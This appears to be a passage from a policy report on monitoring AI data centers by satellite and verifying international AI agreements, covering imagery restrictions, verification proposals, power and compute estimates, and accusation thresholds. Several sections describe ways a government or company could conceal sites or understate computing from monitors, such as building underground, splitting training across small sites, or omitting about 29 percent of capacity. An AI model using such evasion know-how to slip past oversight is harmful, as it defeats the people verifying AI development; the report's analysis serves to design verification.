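Losing satellite images of an American site would harm monitoring less than losing images of a site in the Gulf, where analysts have few public records to use instead. Planet restricted images of the Gulf states for about four months in 2026, while Khazna was supposed to be preparing to open its Ajman data center in December.

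Some data center owners are also part of the imagery business. Google offers free images on Google Earth, and the Federation of American Scientists used one to show a Google data center in Texas. The federation has warned that Google has more than once agreed to censor images for governments. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, has launched satellites for both Planet and Vantor. Neither company is known to have used this position to hide a data center, but an analyst who relied on either would need a second source.

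Companies also control much of the information about chips, and an operator that disliked an estimate could stop answering an analyst's questions.

### What could protect access

No single remedy covers all of these weaknesses.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from companies in several countries | one government cutting off its own companies' images | several governments agreeing to the same request |
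| Storing images in advance | losing the earlier image needed for a comparison | seeing anything built after the cutoff |
| Free Sentinel-2 images | the cost of watching many sites for construction | counting cooling fans or identifying chips |
| Disclosing donors and customers | readers not knowing about a conflict | donors influencing which sites a group studies |

Using suppliers from several countries is the best protection against a repeat of April 2026. An American request has no legal force over Airbus, although the EU's decision in July shows that allies may agree to one. China would have little reason to hide American data centers. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese companies could easily supply images that American ones withheld. But analysts would have to check Chinese images for tampering, as the *Washington Post* did with Iran's,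 and an American group might break US sanctions by buying from some of the sellers.

Analysts can rely on stored images only if they keep their own copies, because providers can restrict access to past images. Planet's April restriction reached back almost four weeks, and Vantor's controls can cover historical images. Buying one cheap scene of every site in Epoch AI's database would cost $37,000, a modest amount for protection against losing access, provided that the license lets the group keep and publish the images.

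In a Sentinel-2 image, a data hall 300 meters long and 100 meters wide covers about 300 pixels, enough to follow construction, but each fan at Microsoft's Fairwater site is smaller than one pixel. A 24-hour delay in getting images would hardly matter for a building that takes two years to go up, but a longer one might. Free images also depend on public budgets. A free Landsat image helped date the factory at Hasaka, but the Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat satellite, according to CJR, and asked NASA to study whether companies could take over.

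Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, wants to avoid governments and their contracts altogether. He cofounded Common Space, a nonprofit that plans a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. As of May 2026, it still needed money to build the satellite and a country outside US control to license it. That country would then have the power to restrict the images.

Disclosing funding is cheaper and could start immediately. A useful disclosure would name the customers as well as the donors, and say whether any of them owns a site in the study or could delay or edit the study. But disclosure would not have settled the dispute over Khushab, because readers could not have learned from a complete list of the Institute's donors whether the metal ring was a reactor vessel.

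## What outside monitors could verify in an agreement on AI

No treaty limits AI data centers or training runs, but since 2024 researchers have published proposals for checking compliance with one. Most would use satellite images, usually collected by governments, but would rely more on inspections, chip tracking and informants.

### How much weight the proposals put on satellites

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) were fairly optimistic about satellites. Their paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, lists ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs, beginning with satellite and aerial images. They expected infrared images to reveal the computers' heat even where an owner had hidden the building. They classed all of this imaging as "national technical means," the arms control term for monitoring that a country does by itself, without the other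 side's permission. Yet one of their examples came from a nongovernmental group, Open Nuclear Network, which had used commercial images to show new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more doubtful. They listed satellites under national intelligence operations, along with spies and communications surveillance, and thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They recommended concentrating on the chips. Fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips, and if inspectors track each chip from the factory, they don't need satellites to find it later.

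Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
4. whistleblower programs
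5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Baker and colleagues put satellite images and open-source information outside the layers, among 15 "supplementary" mechanisms that they consider either too narrow or clearly possible to evade. They see an indirect use for the images, because an owner who has to hide from satellites must take other risks. For example, few companies know how to build a data center underwater, and their employees might reveal the project.

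Baker and colleagues also warn that an independent verifier would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The United States, for example, gave the IAEA the coordinates of Natanz before the site became public.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, including these three, and found that six of the eight include satellites. The paper divides monitoring into keeping known chips under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The proposals cover control of known chips most fully, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. If chip tracking worked, monitors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

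An agreement could also protect monitoring. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorize national technical means, such as satellites, and forbid the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. But copying that clause might not help a nonprofit whose supplier stops delivering images at a government's request, as Planet did in 2026. To protect outside monitoring, negotiators would need to add a promise not to restrict commercial images of data centers.

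### What carries over from nuclear monitoring

A large AI data center is easier to see than a centrifuge plant, which may be no bigger than a large supermarket. A 500-megawatt data center needs a lot of cooling equipment and a big power supply. Construction also takes so long that analysts who missed the first month would have many more chances to notice it.

Hiding such a site would be possible but awkward. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an owner could build underground, put the data center inside a power plant, or pump the heat into a large body of water. Analysts studying Yongbyon already watch for water leaving a reactor there. An owner could also generate all its power on site to avoid the grid and the utility's records, but the generators might reveal the site. The gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which also used grid power, were visible from the air.

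Outside monitors would also help other countries check the accusations that rival governments make against each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence agencies could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States, since each would have an interest in doing so. But a rival also has an interest in exaggerating, and it can be wrong. The United States had excellent satellites in 2003, yet it invaded Iraq to remove weapons programs that had mostly ended years earlier. A smaller country could at least examine an outside monitor's published estimate and ask someone else to repeat the analysis.

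### Heim and Pilz's objection

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected that satellite images reveal too little about the number of chips, their type and their power use. This is a bigger problem for some agreements than for others. Heim also helped write the six-layer scheme, so its unfavorable assessment of satellite images is not independent support for the objection.

In a 2026 reply, the Federation of American Scientists defended using satellite images to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It also recommended that international organizations consider using them to help verify future agreements, and cited the IAEA's imagery team as a precedent.

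Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment have been close to the true figure in the few cases it could check, although the equipment indicates only how much power a site could use, not how much it is using.

Outside monitors need to know the type of chip, as well as the power, to estimate a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four kinds of Google chips at one site in Nebraska. In September 2026 it put the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projected 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. That would be about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. An analyst who knew the exact power in September 2026 but assumed the 2028 mix of chips would estimate about 540,000 H100-equivalents instead of 199,000.

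Analysts usually calculate the number of chips from the electrical power and the type of chip, so the number is no easier to determine. The federation's reply therefore works for an agreement that limits buildings or electricity, but monitors would need another source of evidence about the chips if the agreement limited computing.

### Sites too small to recognize

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need a large array of cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

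A data center with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes mainly from software by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above that size in its test and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many other buildings it mistook for data centers, which matters just as much. If the software flagged 3 percent of a million buildings, analysts would have to rule out most of those 30,000 by the size and arrangement of their cooling towers.

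The test also involved data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though they think 100,000 would be hard to hide.

Small sites matter more if they can work together, and Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train one model across many data centers. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each do the work of a single site with 100,000. Each small site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. A government determined to cheat could afford to split up the work even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent.

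The computing needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better methods cut it by a factor of three each year, and that chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts, would need about 6 megawatts of new chips two years later. In about the time it takes to build one big data center, the project would go from needing an obvious site to fitting in one that satellites would probably miss.

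The rates date from 2024 and could have changed. Large sites still matter because a developer with more computing power can use the same improvements to train an even better model. Watching the biggest data centers is therefore more useful for an agreement about the most capable AI than for one that bans a fixed level of ability.

### The two fields side by side

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts. They said this was probably an undercount because it left out some company-owned and Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, which use a lot of power around the clock and can be mistaken for AI data centers.

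| | Nuclear programs | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | a few key plants per country | probably more than 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts, only some of them for AI |
| Civilian lookalikes | factories and ordinary tunnels | warehouses, ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines |
| Construction time | often several years | usually 18 to 30 months |
| Public records | few | many in the United States, some in China, few in the Gulf |
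| Inspectors to follow up | the IAEA, if the country lets it in | none |
| From building to capability | a reactor's cooling towers give its power to within about a factor of two, but a centrifuge hall shows much less | cooling equipment usually gives IT power to within a factor of 1.4, but not the type of chips or what they are doing |
| Use from another country | somebody has to ship the material | the user needs only an internet connection |

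The biggest difference governments could fix between nuclear and AI monitoring is probably that AI has no inspectors. When the Institute published its images of Natanz, the IAEA was already arranging a visit and could determine what the building was. Nobody has the right to enter a foreign data center to count its chips.

Remote use of chips is harder to deal with. Uranium from a foreign enrichment plant has to be shipped, and the shipment can be intercepted, but a company can rent chips abroad, train a model on them and download the result. The chips could be in a country that had not joined the agreement, and satellite images would show only a busy data center there. Even for Google's own data center in Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative."

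Two of the eight proposals would require computing companies to identify their customers. A third, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement. Outside analysts could not check compliance with either rule from images.

### "No new site above 100 megawatts"

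A ban on large new data centers would be the easiest term for outside monitors to verify. They would probably find most sites of that size with their current methods, as long as nobody was hiding them.

Outside analysts could not estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment early in construction, because builders install that equipment late. Until then, analysts would have only the size of the buildings and any permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that not all construction information is public even in the United States, because state and local laws vary. Once the cooling equipment was in place, analysts could still prove little from an estimate of 120 megawatts, because it could be off by a factor of 1.4.

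An agreement would also have to define a site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and have the same operator or chip owner. Under that rule, a company could build two 90-megawatt data centers 12 kilometers apart, connect them by cable, and stay within the limit. An agreement could prevent this by counting everything one company builds in a region, but monitors would then have to prove who owned each building.

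An agreement would also have to define "new." Colossus 1 went into an existing factory, so analysts searching for cleared land would have missed it. They would have had to notice the cooling equipment and turbines.

Cryptocurrency mines would cause false alarms. The 137 American mines have a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each, and the largest use up to 500. The owner of a real mine could answer an accusation by showing its output, which Baker and colleagues note anyone can quickly verify with near certainty. That would show only that somebody had done the mining, so an inspector would still have to confirm that it was done at that site and that the building held nothing else.

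### "Every large site is on a list"

If governments had to declare their large AI data centers, outside monitors could easily check whether a declared site existed and whether its buildings roughly matched the description. They could also look for undeclared sites. Finding one clear case would be strong evidence of a violation, and analysts would not need to estimate the site's capacity exactly if it was far above the size that governments had to declare.

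Finding no missing sites would be much weaker evidence that the list was complete. Epoch AI's database grew from 75 sites on August 4, 2026, to 99 in early December. Some of the additions may have been new sites, but analysts were clearly still adding older ones that nobody had tried to hide.

The more sites a cheater hides, the more likely monitors are to find at least one. If they have a chance *p* of finding each hidden site, and the searches are independent, their chance of finding at least one of *n* sites is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

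| Chance of finding each site | One hidden site | Three hidden sites | Five hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |

Epoch AI's database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but most of the sites in it have owners who publicize them. For a government that hides its sites and keeps them out of public records, the bottom row is probably more realistic than the top row. If that government needs only one hidden site, it has a good chance of keeping it secret.

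Chip records would help more than additional images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have a known owner. They think most of the other 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of a hidden site only very loosely, since a million H100s would have nearly as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 had in late November 2026.

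Inspectors would need the right to visit a suspicious building at short notice. They could also interview people who build and supply data centers. The draft superintelligence treaty mentions researchers, data center operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who install heating and cooling. Journalists and analysts found the engineer at Hasaka and the contractor at Matiran in much the same way, but an official program could also protect and reward people who came forward.

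### "No more than 500 megawatts"

Suppose an agreement capped a site at 500 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the remaining errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, a site legally using its full 500 megawatts would have a 10 percent chance of an estimate above 700 megawatts (500 × 1.4).

An estimate of 600 megawatts therefore doesn't support an accusation, and 700 is about the lowest figure that justifies asking the owner for an explanation. The table shows the effect of stricter standards. It assumes the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of twice the true value is as likely as an estimate of half the true value.

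| Accuse if the estimate is above | Chance of wrongly accusing a site at 500 MW | Chance of catching a site at 700 MW | Chance of catching a site at 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 770 MW | 5% | 36% | 84% |
| 920 MW | 1% | 15% | 62% |

A cap would give companies a reason to build right up to it. If the cap were 500 megawatts and 20 sites were exactly at it, monitors who accused every site with an estimate above 700 megawatts would wrongly accuse about two of them. Raising the threshold to 920 megawatts would make even one false accusation unlikely, but the monitors would then miss most sites that were 40 percent over the cap.

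Monitors should ask questions when their estimate reaches 700 megawatts and make a public accusation only when it exceeds about 920. Even that higher threshold may assume too much accuracy. Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site was about four times too high, an error that should almost never happen under the bell curve in the table. Monitors would need to confirm the type of cooling equipment before accusing anyone.

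An estimate would have to be below about 360 megawatts (500 ÷ 1.4) to give similar confidence that a site was within the cap. If the estimate fell between 360 and 700 megawatts, monitors could not tell from the images with that confidence whether the site exceeded the cap.

A second estimate by a different method would narrow that range. Averaging two independent estimates, each with the same error as the first, would lower the 700-megawatt line to about 630. Analysts made two such estimates for Colossus 2, one from its cooling equipment and one from its gas turbines. Inspectors could get a far more accurate figure from the electricity meter, which a utility could read without entering the building.

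If the cap applied to a company's or a country's total, some of the errors would cancel out. For five sites of 100 megawatts each, with independent errors, the line would be at about 600 megawatts. It would stay at 700 if all five used the same model of cooling unit and the analysts had overestimated its capacity. The total would also leave out any site that the monitors had not found, so they could show that a country was over its cap but hardly ever that it was under.

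A cap on power would also become a weaker limit on computing as chips improved. If Epoch AI's projection is right, Google's Omaha site could reach four and a half times its current computing capacity by 2028 while staying below 500 megawatts.

### "No training run above a set size"

A limit on training runs would be the hardest term for outsiders to check, because they can't see what the chips are doing. They could at most work out which sites are too small to exceed the limit.

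The proposals that set a limit measure a training run by its total number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans starting at 10^24 operations in the draft superintelligence treaty, at 10^25 in another proposal and at 10^27 in two more. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the shortest time in which a site could reach each limit is:

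| Site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| Colossus 2 in late November 2026, with 1.11 million | 38 minutes | 6 hours | 26 days |

With a limit of 10^27, outside monitors could concentrate on the largest sites, because a site too small for them to detect could not exceed the limit by itself in any reasonable time, though a group of such sites working together could. With a limit of 10^24, a site that satellites might miss could finish an illegal run in a few days. Colossus 2 could exceed even the highest limit in less than a month.

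Inspectors would have to follow up inside the data center. Baker and colleagues describe one approach in which the operator declares all the work its chips have done. Verifiers then rerun a sample of that work on computers they trust and use sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. The technical versions of this approach still need a lot of research. Whistleblower programs could start sooner, since hundreds of people usually help develop a leading model. However, AI could reduce that number by automating their jobs.

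Outside analysts could independently estimate a site's total capacity, and inspectors could compare that estimate with the operator's declaration. The comparison would expose an operator who declared only a small part of its computing, but not one who hid a moderate share. If the estimate's margin of error is a factor of 1.4, an operator could leave out about 29 percent of its computing and still make a declaration consistent with an accurate outside estimate. At Colossus 2, 29 percent is about 320,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^27 operations in about three months.
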